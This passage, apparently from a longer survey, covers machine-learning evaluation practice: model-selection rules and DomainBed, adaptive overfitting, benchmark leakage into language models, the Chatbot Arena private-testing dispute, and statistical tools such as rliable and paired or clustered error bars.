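Equal budgets fix how many models each team may train, but each team still has to choose one to report. Two teams could train the same 60 models and publish different scores because one picked the model with the best validation score and the other picked the one with the best test score. The selection rule is therefore part of the method. If researchers don't fix the rule in advance, they can pick by test score, as several of the audited recommender projects did.

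Choosing a model by its validation score works when the validation and test data come from the same source. Researchers in *domain generalization* deliberately take them from different sources, so they had to think harder about how to choose a model. The field also has comparable scores from before and after it adopted a standard rule.

### DomainBed's three rules

Domain generalization methods train a model on data from several sources, or domains, to perform well on a domain it has never seen. The PACS dataset, for example, has 9,991 pictures of seven kinds of object in four styles: photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Researchers train on three styles and test on the fourth, repeating this with each style as the test domain. Specialised methods use the domain labels during training. One, CORAL, pushes the network towards features with similar statistics in every training domain. Plain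 training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), pools the pictures and minimises the average error.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argued that whoever proposes a method should also specify how to select a model, because readers may otherwise credit the method with gains that came from inconsistent tuning. They built DomainBed, a shared test suite with three selection rules:

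- *Training-domain validation* sets aside part of each training domain and picks the model with the best score on those parts.
- *Leave-one-domain-out* trains several models per hyperparameter setting, each without one of the training domains, and scores each model on the domain it missed. The team then retrains on all the training domains with the setting that had the best average. This imitates the real task more closely but takes more computation.
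- *Test-domain validation*, also called the oracle, picks the model with the best score on data from the test domain. Nobody could do this in practice, since the test domain is supposed to be unknown. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ask researchers to label such results clearly and limit their access to the test domain. DomainBed itself allows one look per setting, at the end of training.

The oracle rule inflates scores. *Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that methods with more hyperparameters and training tricks benefit more, because they have more ways to fit the test domain. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured inflation of between 0.07 and 1.26 percentage points on four groups of test domains.

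DomainBed also gives every method the same tuning budget of 20 random hyperparameter settings with three seeds each, or 60 models per test domain. The five main datasets have 22 domains in total, so a full evaluation of one method takes 1,320 training runs, and leave-one-domain-out takes several times as many.

### Plain training matched the specialised methods

Under training-domain validation, plain training had an average accuracy of 63.3% on the five datasets. *SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021) lists DomainBed's scores for 13 specialised methods, which range from 58.8% to 64.5%. Nine of the 13 did worse than plain training, and the best, CORAL, beat it by only 1.2 points, which is about the size of the largest inflation that Yu and colleagues later measured for the oracle rule.

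The effect of the selection rule was clearest on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colours mislead the model at test time. Papers had reported large gains from specialised methods on this dataset. According to *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that most of these gains vanished when researchers couldn't use the test domain to choose a model.

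### Which later methods did better

Since 2020, several methods have clearly beaten DomainBed's score for plain training. The scores below are averages over the same five datasets with the same network design, ResNet-50.

| Method | Year of score | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 2020 | 63.3% |
| CORAL, the best specialised method in DomainBed | 2020 | 64.5% |
| SWAD | 2021 | 66.9% |
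| MIRO combined with SWAD | 2022 | 68.1% |
| ERM++, a better-tuned form of plain training | 2023 | 68.9% |
| ERM++ without its stronger starting model | 2023 | 67.6% |

SWAD averages the network's weights over many training steps, from the point where the validation loss stops improving until it clearly rises. Part of its lead over plain training came from an unequal comparison. Cha and colleagues found that DomainBed's limit of 5,000 steps was too short for DomainNet, the largest dataset, so they tripled the limit. This change alone raised plain training on DomainNet from 40.9% to 44.0%. They report both figures, but their headline comparison uses the lower one. Their own re-run of plain training averaged 64.2% on the five datasets, which reduces SWAD's lead from 3.6 points to a still substantial 2.7.

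Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023), in *ERM++*, then improved the baseline itself. They started from a better pretrained network, trained until the validation score stopped rising, retrained on the training and validation data together, and averaged the weights. The result beat every earlier method in their comparison. Without the better starting network it scored 67.6%, slightly below the best earlier combination, so the claim that plain training had overtaken the specialised methods depends on that network. Removing weight averaging lowered the score most, to 65.9%.

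Most of the progress after DomainBed therefore came from general training techniques. Neither SWAD nor ERM++ makes much use of the domain labels that were supposed to be essential to solving the problem. Adding CORAL to SWAD gained another 0.4 points.

It is unclear how many later papers followed the whole protocol, but some prominent ones did not. Cha and colleagues searched a smaller range of hyperparameters to save computation. Teterwak and colleagues mostly used DomainBed's default settings. Both teams kept the test domain out of model selection but dropped the equal random search, probably because 1,320 runs per method takes a lot of computation. Yu and colleagues also note that researchers can get around the protocol by using test results to choose the hyperparameter range, then following the rules within it.

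### The starting model may decide the ranking

Domain generalization methods start from a network already trained on a large collection of images. DomainBed standardised this network, but newer papers use much stronger ones. In the ERM++ study, changing only the starting weights produced average scores that ranged from 62.3% to 68.4% for ResNet-50, and from 65.3% to 78.6% for ViT-B, a larger design. By comparison, the scores of DomainBed's 13 specialised methods differed by less than six points.

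The starting model may also have already seen the test domain during pretraining. Teterwak and colleagues searched LAION-400M, a public set of web images similar to those used to pretrain many models, for copies of the benchmark pictures. They found near-exact duplicates of about 8% of the pictures they sampled from OfficeHome, 9% from PACS and 7.5% from DomainNet, but none from the other two datasets.

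Yu and colleagues tested how much the standard starting network, pretrained on labelled ImageNet photos, contributes to results. They compared training the whole network with training only its last layer, which leaves the pretrained features unchanged. On OfficeHome, a dataset of household and office objects, training only the last layer scored higher (67.9% against 65.5%). On the sketches in PACS, which look nothing like ImageNet photos, it scored far lower (45.9% against 77.1%). So on domains that resemble the pretraining data, a method can score well by changing the pretrained network very little. This may partly explain why weight averaging does so well, because it keeps the network closer to its starting point.

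One paper recommends starting from networks trained without labels and testing each trained model on several unseen domains, so that nobody can tune it to a single domain. The ranking of ten methods changed when they were re-run under these rules.

Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, divided the benchmark pictures by how closely the starting model matched each one to its correct label before any further training. The starting model was a version of CLIP, which is trained to match images with captions. They treated a low match as a sign that pretraining had not covered the picture well.

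| Training after CLIP | Pictures CLIP matched well | Pictures CLIP matched poorly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| Plain training | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CLIPood, a recent method | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| MIRO with weight averaging, older methods | 84.1% | 57.2% |
| Training that includes the test domain | 91.0% | 75.8% |

Scores drop from the first column to the second partly because the poorly matched pictures are harder. Even a model trained on the test domain, which serves as an upper bound, loses 15 points. But CLIPood's gap to that upper bound grows from 6 points to 19, and it does no better than the older combination on the poorly matched pictures.

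CLIPood beats plain training by at least 10 points in both columns, but that baseline may be weak. Teterwak and colleagues' ERM++, starting from a different version of CLIP, averaged 76.9% on the full datasets, close to CLIPood's 78.1%. Plain training in the newer study averaged only 65.5%.

### When validation data can't pick the best model

A selection rule can treat every method equally and still choose a poor model. *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal* (Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) compared how sets of 48 models trained on biology tasks ranked on validation data and on differently distributed test data. On tasks about the properties of molecules, the rank correlation was between 0.44 and 0.77, so validation was a useful guide. On two protein tasks it was 0.01 and −0.10, so choosing by validation was no better than choosing at random. In one of these,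 every test protein was fitter than the fittest training protein, and the best model for the test proteins was much wider than the one that scored best on validation data.

They then tried to select models by properties of the trained network, such as how sharply its error rises when the weights change, but this didn't reliably help. On one protein task, one such measure appeared to beat validation in all 20 repetitions, but most of the models it picked had collapsed to giving nearly the same answer for every protein.

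### Hidden test sets and adaptive overfitting

A selection rule in a paper works only if the researchers follow it. Competitions and leaderboards can enforce one by hiding the test answers and scoring the entries themselves. The original worry behind hidden test sets was *adaptive overfitting*, or overfitting through repeated use of the same test set. This can happen even if nobody trains on the test data, because researchers who keep only the changes that raise the test score gradually fit their designs to those particular examples.

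Reporting the best of several scores exaggerates a model's accuracy less when the test set is larger. Suppose a team compares 20 equally good models that are each right 80% of the time. On 10,000 examples, the standard deviation of a score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10,000), or 0.4 percentage points. By the formula for the expected best of n attempts, the highest of the 20 scores would be about 0.75 points too high. On 100 examples, it would be 7.5 points too high. Real models make many of the same mistakes, so their scores are correlated and the effect is smaller.

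By 2019, researchers had tuned models against the same ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test images for almost a decade. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for both by following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. They divided the possible causes into three:

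drop in accuracy = adaptive overfitting + difference between the old and new images + sampling error.

The new test sets were large enough to rule out sampling error as the main cause. To separate the other two causes, Recht and colleagues compared models of different ages. Later models lost less accuracy than earlier ones, whereas adaptive overfitting should have made them lose more, because they came from more tuning on the old images. On ImageNet, the new accuracy was roughly 1.11 times the old accuracy minus 20.2 points, so a 10-point lead on the old images became an 11-point lead on the new ones. The models' ranking hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and they could recover almost the original scores by keeping only the easiest ones.

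In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues avoided the problem of harder images by studying 120 competitions on the website Kaggle. Kaggle usually splits each test set at random. Entrants see their scores on one part during the competition, while their scores on the other part stay secret until the end and decide the winner. A systematic gap between the two scores is a sign of adaptive overfitting. Even among the best entries, the gap was typically under one percentage point, although the most popular competition they examined closely had 35,247 submissions. The few large gaps occurred where the test set was very small or the split wasn't random. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum size for a test set.

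An inflation of just under one point would not mislead anyone about a decade of progress in image recognition, but it would be enough to produce the 0.9-point gain in the lucky-run case. Kaggle's entrants also had more reason to be careful than researchers writing an ordinary paper, because they knew that secret data would decide the result.

### When the test leaks into training

For language models, the greater danger is now that test questions end up in the training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four public base models (models not yet trained as assistants) on 20 benchmarks. The researchers gave each model a test question and let it keep writing after its answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, with the reference solutions, including a spelling mistake in one of them.

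The team then recalculated the scores, counting every leaked question as wrong. ERNIE's average score fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last of the four models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points. The correction is harsh, because a model might have solved some of the leaked questions without the leak, but the original ranking is plainly unreliable.

Hiding a test helps only while the test stays hidden. In the same study, the AI agent Kimi-K3.1-Pro appeared to state rules that exist only in the hidden tests of Terminal-Bench 4.0 on 9 of 63 tasks, while its predecessor appeared to do so on one. An automatic judge identified these cases, so the exact counts are uncertain.

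*NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of questions about Thai law, divides its questions into three parts to prepare for leaks. The leaderboard uses a hidden part that is never published, developers can use a public part for validation, and a reserve of 672 questions can replace the hidden part if it leaks. The organisers made the hidden and public parts equally hard, so a model that does much better on the public questions than on the hidden ones was probably trained on them.

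### The dispute over private testing on Chatbot Arena

Visitors to Chatbot Arena type any prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a rating for each model. There is no fixed test set to leak, but developers could test several unreleased variants and publish the score of only one.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4, and that Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. It found none from academic laboratories. Private testing also gives companies more user prompts, which they can train on. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

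Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to test how much a second attempt could help. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. They also simulated the benefit of submitting many variants, but reported it inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one part of the paper and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

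LMArena's operators disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They objected that the spread of scores in the simulation was arbitrary and that the identical copies had overlapping margins of error. By their own analysis, 50 private tests with 3,000 votes would raise a score by only about 11 points, and the advantage would fade as new votes came in. They also said that their policy, public since March 2024, allowed any developer to test private variants.

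The operators have the better case on how much a score can rise by luck. The identical copies had margins of about ±21 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 11. The best of 50 such copies would gain about 25 points (2.25 × 11), or less if each copy received more votes. That is enough to move a model several places in a crowded ranking, but far less than 100 points.

Luck is only part of the advantage of testing many variants. If the variants really differ in quality, the best one keeps its lead however many people vote. LMArena sees this as a benefit, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. It does benefit someone choosing a chatbot, provided the developer releases the variant that earned the score. The Decoder reports that Meta acknowledged using a version of Llama 4 optimised for the benchmark, and that the unoptimised model did much worse. For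 someone comparing two companies' methods, the comparison is also unequal if one company tested 27 variants and the other tested one, because the first had a larger tuning budget.

Singh and colleagues wanted the operators to publish every score, including scores for private variants, and to limit each developer to perhaps three variants at a time. The operators adopted neither proposal. Under the April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, every developer may still test several variants privately, and Arena shares those results only with the developer. Arena marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. The new votes correct for a lucky early score, but developers who test more variants still have an advantage.

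### The running examples under a selection rule

In the lucky-run case, the team picked the best of 20 runs by test score. Suppose it picks by validation score instead and then reports that run's test score. How much of the false gain disappears depends on r, the correlation between validation and test scores across the runs:

expected test score = 80.0 + r × 0.5 × 1.87.

If the runs differ only in which test examples they happen to get right, r is zero, the expected score is 80.0 and the gain disappears. If some seeds really produce better models, r is higher, and at r = 0.5 the expected score is about 80.5. The chosen model would then be better than average, but the method itself would be no better, and the baseline could improve in the same way if its team also picked the best of 20 seeds.

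In the untuned-baseline case, the settings cause the differences in score, so the best setting does well on both validation and test data. A proper selection rule picks that setting, and the test score is still 80.9, compared with 80.0 for the untuned baseline.

| Rule | Untuned-baseline case | Lucky-run case, if r = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick by test score | 80.9 against 80.0 | 80.9 against 80.0 |
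| Pick the new method's model by validation score | 80.9 against 80.0 | 80.0 against 80.0 |
| Give both methods 20 attempts and pick by validation score | 80.9 against 80.9 | 80.0 against 80.0 |

A hidden test set doesn't correct for an untuned baseline either, because the organisers score whatever model they receive. DomainBed exposed weak baselines because it applied the same hyperparameter search and selection rule to plain training as to the specialised methods.

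## Statistical tools for reporting results

Once a team has chosen which model to report, readers need to know how much its score would change if somebody repeated the experiment. A margin of error estimates this, but it covers only the factors that the team varied or allowed for.

### Four sources of variation

If a team started again from scratch, the seed, the split into training and test data, and the hyperparameters chosen in its search could all differ. The test questions could also differ if someone wrote the test again.

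*A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models* (Williams, 2026) distinguishes fixed factors, which researchers want to compare, from random factors, across which their conclusion should hold. A claim that one trained model is better than another should hold for new test questions, while a claim that one training method is better should also hold for new seeds and new training data.

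Error bars often come from changing only the seed. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, modelled the sources together and found that data sampling, starting values and hyperparameter choice all had a marked effect on results. If the sources act independently, their variances (squared standard deviations) add up. The average of k runs that share one data split and one hyperparameter search then has

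variance = σ²(split) + σ²(tuning) + σ²(seed) / k.

Suppose the seed, the data split and the hyperparameter search each contribute a standard deviation of 0.5 points. A team that runs 20 seeds would report a standard error (the standard deviation of an estimate) of 0.5 / √20, or about 0.11 points. But all 20 runs share one split and one hyperparameter search, so the real figure is √(0.25 + 0.25 + 0.0125) ≈ 0.72, more than six times as large. Extra seeds would hardly reduce it. If the team also drew a new split for each run, the figure would fall to about 0.52 without extra training, though the real benefit is smaller because splits drawn from one dataset overlap. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend this kind of shortcut because repeating the whole hyperparameter search usually takes too much compute.

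The size of each source depends on the task. *Classification of recurrence status after surgical treatment of chronic subdural hemorrhage* describes a model that predicts whether a bleed around the brain will return. The researchers redrew the data split 20 times with fixed hyperparameters. The model's AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect model, ranged from 0.640 to 0.804 and averaged 0.707. They had originally reported 0.688, but a team with a luckier first split could have honestly reported 0.80.

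How much the random seed matters depends on the setting. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained the same image classifier 60,000 times with different seeds, and accuracy ranged over 1.4 percentage points. But when Jordan split the test pictures into two halves, the quarter of runs that scored best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second. The lucky seeds had suited particular pictures rather than produced better models. Jordan did find real differences between runs when training was very short, when one large language model was fine-tuned, and when the test data came from a different source.

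*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that scores from language-model training runs that differed only in their seed varied about twice as much as the sampling error on a 1,000-question test would suggest. The team had been comparing training recipes as if the same recipe would always give the same score.

Hyperparameters can matter even more. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025), a study of how much private text leaks from language models, reports that hyperparameters caused about twice as much spread as seeds. Sources of variation can also interact, and then their variances don't simply add up. In *The FID Lottery* (2026), some starting values for image generators ranked among the best with one draw of training data and noise and among the worst with another.

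### How rliable works

Reinforcement learning researchers often test on many tasks with very few runs of each. *RLiable* (Agarwal and Castro, 2021) estimates that five full-length runs on each of 50 Atari games take more than 1,000 days of GPU time. With three colleagues, Agarwal and Castro published tools for drawing more reliable conclusions from a few runs, along with a software library called rliable.

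An agent run three times on each of the 26 games in Atari 100k gets 78 scores. Researchers scale these so that random play gets 0 and an average human gets 1.

The first step is to summarise the scores. The *interquartile mean* drops the lowest and highest quarter of all 78 scores and averages the rest. One game can dominate an ordinary mean. For example, an agent that scores 20 on one game and 0.3 on the other 25 has a mean of about 1.06, which sounds superhuman, but an interquartile mean of 0.3. The median across games has a different weakness, because it can stay the same even if the agent scores zero on nearly half of them.

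A *stratified bootstrap interval* then estimates how much the summary would change with new runs. For each game, the program draws three scores at random from the three available, with replacement, so one run may appear twice and another not at all. It calculates the interquartile mean of the 78 drawn scores and repeats the process many times. The interval is the middle 95% of the results. Drawing within each game keeps every game equally represented, but the interval then reflects only the variation between runs on these 26 games, not the choice of games. With only three runs per game, the interval tends to be too narrow, by about 18% for an ordinary mean (√(2/3) ≈ 0.82).

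A *performance profile* plots the share of runs that score above each possible threshold, so it shows the spread of scores that a single average hides. If one agent's curve is higher everywhere, that agent is better at every threshold. The curves often cross, because few agents win on all games.

The *probability of improvement* is the chance that a run of the new agent beats a run of the old one on the same game, averaged over games. It doesn't measure how large the wins are. Suppose the new agent's runs on a game score 5, 7 and 9 and the old agent's score 4, 6 and 8. The new agent wins six of the nine possible pairings, so the probability on that game is 67%.

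### What changed on Atari 100k

Papers on Atari 100k had reported median scores from a few runs with no margin of error. Agarwal and Castro found that these scores were typically higher or lower than the median expected from such experiments. They were too high for the newer agents CURL, SPR and DrQ, and too low for DER, an earlier agent used as a baseline. Part of the apparent progress from DER to the newer agents was therefore due to luck.

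The tools also cast doubt on results from other benchmarks. On the full set of Atari games, the ranking of agents depended on which average the researchers used. On a set of simulated robot tasks, the 95% confidence intervals of most algorithms overlapped heavily. On Procgen, a benchmark that tests how well agents cope with new game levels, some claimed improvements were only 50–70% likely.

Agarwal and Castro suggest that some of the Procgen gains could be spurious. The figure reported for each gain is the chance that a run of the new agent beats a run of the agent it is compared with, which is easy to mistake for the chance that the new method is better. Their reading is fair when the figure is near 50%, but 65% with a narrow interval is evidence of a real improvement, though a small or inconsistent one.

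### Adoption, and whether reporting improved

*Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tanaka and Mahmood, 2026) calls the bootstrap interval for the interquartile mean one of the most popular measures of uncertainty in the field.

People can misread a confidence interval. It shows how well the researchers know the average, so it shrinks as they add runs, however erratic the algorithm is. Tanaka and Mahmood ran two algorithms 100 times on each of 59 control tasks. The scores departed significantly from a bell curve in about two thirds of the cases. On a task that involves swinging up a pendulum, 30% of the runs of an algorithm called PPO failed, and even a band of one standard deviation around the mean left the failures out. The interquartile mean hides failures by design, since on a single task it discards the worst quarter of runs. Tanaka and Mahmood propose reporting the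 distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles as a share of the possible range. This is more useful than a tight interval around the average for anyone who has to rely on one trained agent.

It's much less clear whether reporting has improved overall. Bean, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 16% used statistical tests in their comparisons. Williams recalls reviewing five papers for a top conference, only one of which compared its models satisfactorily. These figures show that good practice is still far from universal, but there are no earlier figures to show whether it is becoming more common. The share of papers with tests is also a crude measure, since a paper can report good uncertainty intervals without running a statistical test.

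### Error bars for language-model tests

A language model's score also depends on which questions are on the test. Evan Miller's 2024 paper *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, which Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) summarises, treats the questions as a sample from a much larger pool of possible ones. If a model is right with probability p on n unrelated questions, then

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n).

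At 50% accuracy on 30 questions, the standard error is √(0.25 / 30), or about 9 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side, from 32% to 68%. Narrowing it to three points either side would take nearly 1,100 questions.

The formula gives standard errors that are too small when questions come in groups, such as ten questions about the same passage. One error in interpreting the passage may make all ten answers wrong, so they carry less information than answers to ten separate questions. *Clustered* standard errors allow for this by treating the passage as the unit. Anthropic reports that on popular tests, clustered standard errors can be more than three times as large as the simple ones. In a more extreme case from Williams, a test of mouse-tracking software had 20,343 one-second examples from only 176 combinations of a mouse and a video clip. Williams averaged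 the scores within each combination and used a sample size of 176. *Scoring Metrics*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software Inspect, describes a built-in option for clustered errors.

*Paired* comparisons make the error bars smaller. When two models answer the same questions, hard questions pull both scores down together, so the gap between the scores is steadier than either score. Suppose two models answer the same 500 questions. The first alone is right on 25, the second alone is right on 15, and on the other 460 they are both right or both wrong. The gap is 10 / 500, or 2 points. Scoring each question +1, −1 or 0 gives

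paired standard error = √((40/500 − 0.02²) / 500) ≈ 1.3 points.

The 95% interval for the gap runs from about −0.5 to 4.5 points, so the models may be equally good. For researchers using classical tests on right-or-wrong answers, Williams recommends McNemar's test, which compares only the 25 and the 15 and gives p ≈ 0.15.

If the two models scored 81% and 79%, ignoring the pairing would give the gap a standard error of 2.5 points, twice as large as with pairing. Pairing helps more when the models' scores on individual questions are more strongly correlated. Anthropic found correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models. When two models are about equally accurate, pairing multiplies the standard error by √(1 − correlation), so at these correlations it gives the same precision as an unpaired comparison with 1.4 to 3.3 times as many questions.

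*Power* is the chance that a test will detect a difference that really exists. If the true gap in the example were 2 points, a paired test on 500 questions would give a significant result only about 35% of the time. To reach the usual target of 80%, the researcher would need about 1,600 questions with pairing or 6,300 without. It's best to calculate power before the experiment, because readers can easily mistake an underpowered test that finds no difference for evidence that there is none.

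### Noise from the model's own answers

Most language models give different answers when asked the same question again. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this prediction noise from the data noise that comes from the choice of questions:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance.

Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces prediction noise but not data noise. Wang found that prediction noise is usually larger than data noise in paired comparisons, so averaging and pairing work best together. The table gives Wang's figures for HumanEval's 164 problems at 50% accuracy.

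| Analysis | Smallest observed gap with p < 0.05 |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 12 points |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per question | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged answers | 2–4 points |

These are thresholds for significance, and a true gap exactly at the threshold would be detected only half the time. Wang also offers a rule of thumb for readers who have only a table of scores. With one answer per question, the paired standard error of a gap is roughly √(p × (1 − p) / n), where p is accuracy and n is the number of questions. This is the same as the standard error of a single model's score. At 80% accuracy on 500 questions, the standard error is 1.8 points, so a reader should doubt most gaps below 3.5 points.

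Whether data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, matters depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on all similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not on all similar questions. Most people who cite a benchmark care about the underlying ability, so they need the wider interval, which accounts for data noise.

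### The dispute over small tests

Miller's simple intervals depend on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent scores follows a bell curve. Bowyer and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, accepted such intervals for tests with thousands of questions but found that they are usually far too narrow on small, specialised tests.

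The problem is clearest when scores are near 0% or 100%. A model that gets all 30 questions right has an estimated standard error of zero, so the interval is 100% to 100%. For 29 right answers, the interval runs from 90% to an impossible 103%. The Wilson interval avoids these results. It includes every true accuracy that is compatible with the observed score, given the standard error that accuracy would imply. It runs from 89% to 100% for a perfect score and from 83% to 99% for 29 out of 30.

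The bell-curve approximation is also unreliable for small paired comparisons. If two models answer the same 30 questions, and five are answered correctly by only the first model and one by only the second, the approximation gives p ≈ 0.09. An exact calculation, which treats the six disagreements as fair coin tosses, gives p ≈ 0.22.

Bowyer and colleagues are right about small tests, but little in Miller's advice on clustering, pairing and power depends on the disputed bell-curve approximation. Better intervals take almost no computation. Inspect's documentation already recommends Wilson intervals for right-or-wrong scores, and *QuantEval* (2026), a benchmark of financial tasks, uses them for its 60 coding problems and the bell-curve approximation for its sets of 660 and 855 questions.

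No formula can make a small test precise, though. UK AISI notes that a single task for an AI agent can cost hundreds of dollars to run, which keeps such tests small. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) compares language models with people on 37 detective-style questions. The best estimate put GPT-5 at the 98th percentile of human performance, but the 95% lower confidence bound was the 86th percentile, after allowing for variation between runs, the small number of questions and a human sample of five.

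### What error bars leave out

With enough questions, any gap becomes statistically significant, even one too small to matter. Williams therefore recommends deciding in advance which differences are negligible and then estimating the probability of a larger one. Suppose that gaps under 1 point are negligible in the 500-question example. Treating the uncertainty as a bell curve around the observed gap gives a probability of about 79% that the first model is better by more than a point, 20% that the two are practically equal and 1% that the second is better by more than a point. These probabilities are more informative than "not significant", which readers may mistake for evidence that the models are the same.

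Running many tests also produces false positives. If a team compares a baseline with 20 equally good variants at the 5% level, at least one variant will look significantly different about 64% of the time, assuming the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. It works only if the team counts every variant it tried, including those it left out of the paper.

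The largest training runs are too expensive to repeat, so researchers can estimate the noise on a small model instead. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) trained a 50-million-parameter model five times and found that the random seed contributed more uncertainty than the choice of validation text. But the spread between seeds was up to three times larger with high learning rates or small batches. If noise varies that much within one model size, researchers can't safely assume that a large run is as noisy as a small one.

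Averaging several checkpoints (saved versions of the model) from one run is a partial substitute. Wang compared two training runs on a 500-problem coding test, and averaging five consecutive checkpoints from each raised the gap between them from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors. This is convincing evidence that one run produced a better model than the other, but much weaker evidence about the training methods, because all the checkpoints in a run share a seed.

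The statistician's approach has critics within machine learning. Ben Recht, who led the ImageNet re-test, argues in *Metascience of pull requests* (2025) that the field progressed mainly because anyone could easily re-run and build on other people's work, not because of significance tests. In *Standard error of what now* (2025), he complains of "statistics creep" in the NeurIPS checklist, which had a single question about error bars in 2021 and asked for more in later years.

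Recht has a point when experiments are quick to re-run and gains are large. For example, image recognition had clearly improved over a decade, and no p-value was needed to show it. The argument is weaker for small gains and for expensive experiments, which few people will re-run. Recht concedes that the 2021 question was reasonable, because it helps to know whether a result is stable or, as in some reinforcement learning, wildly variable.

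### A narrow interval around a false gap

In the lucky-run case, reporting all 20 runs removes the gain, as averaging new runs did. The 95% interval for the method's average is about 79.8 to 80.2, with the baseline's 80.0 in the middle.

The team could still publish misleading error bars. Suppose it reports only its best run, on a test with 10,000 questions, and on 8% of them either the new model or the baseline is right but not both. The paired interval for the gap of 0.9 points then runs from about 0.35 to 1.45, which looks like solid evidence. That interval accounts for the choice of questions but not for the team having picked the best of 20 runs. Readers therefore need to know what an error bar accounts for as well as how wide it is.

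Error bars can't reveal that a baseline is untuned, as the checklist example showed, and running more seeds only makes them narrower. With five seeds per method and a standard deviation of 0.05 points, the 95% interval for the gap between the methods runs from about 0.83 to 0.97 points.

An interval would include the effect of tuning only if the team repeated an equal hyperparameter search for both methods, as in Bouthillier and colleagues' ideal experiment. But five repeats of a 20-setting search would take 100 training runs per method, and a single equal search would already have removed most of the false gain.

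## Whether illusory progress has fallen

Nobody has measured how common illusory progress was before the safeguards and after them. Anyone who says that the safeguards reduced it is relying on an argument with four premises:

1. The safeguards target the faults that produced the illusions.
2. Researchers adopted them.
3. Adoption changed how researchers run experiments as well as how they write them up.
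4. Audits of newer papers find smaller gaps between claimed and real gains.

The first three premises make it plausible that illusory progress has fallen. Only the fourth is direct evidence that it has, and the fourth could be true for reasons unrelated to the safeguards.

### Do the safeguards target the right faults?

| Safeguard | Untuned-baseline case | Lucky-run case |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility checklist | Raises suspicion, but can't show how much tuning would help the baseline | Catches it if the authors report the spread and say that the score is a maximum |
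| Artifact badges, up to Results Reproduced | Misses it | Misses it if the authors fixed the seed |
| Re-run with new seeds | Misses it | Catches it if someone compares the average with the baseline |
| Equal tuning budget | Catches it if the baseline's search range is sensible | Misses it unless teams also report averages |
| Selection by validation score | Misses it unless the baseline gets the same search | Catches it if luck on the validation data and luck on the test data are unrelated |
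| Statistical reporting | Misses it, and narrow error bars can make the gain look more convincing | Catches it if the team includes every run |

Several safeguards help prevent lucky results from being mistaken for progress, and most take little effort. The only reliable remedy for an untuned baseline is to tune both methods equally hard. Unequal tuning was the most common fault in the early audits. The first premise therefore holds for the safeguards as a set, but most of them do little about unequal tuning, which was the fault that mattered most.

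The table does not cover some faults. If a bug weakens the baseline's code, tuning the baseline as much as the new method does not fix the bug. If test questions leaked into a model's training data, its score is too high whatever the tuning budget. Both faults turned up in the newest audits.

### Which safeguards spread, and did experiments change?

The most widely adopted safeguards are those that take the least effort. NeurIPS rejects papers without a checklist, and about half of its 2025 papers came with code that outsiders could download. Equal tuning budgets, the one reliable remedy for untuned baselines, are rare outside a few benchmarks whose organisers require them. Even in domain generalization, prominent later papers dropped DomainBed's rule that every method gets an equal hyperparameter search.

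Changes in the experiments themselves are harder to detect, because readers can't see how models were tuned. The largest test of checklists found that even documentation did not systematically improve faster with them. In *Everyone's a Winner!* (2023), Shehzad and Jannach complained that papers on recommender systems barely documented how the baselines were tuned. Using seven recent neural models, they showed that any of them can look like the best if it is tuned and its competitors are not.

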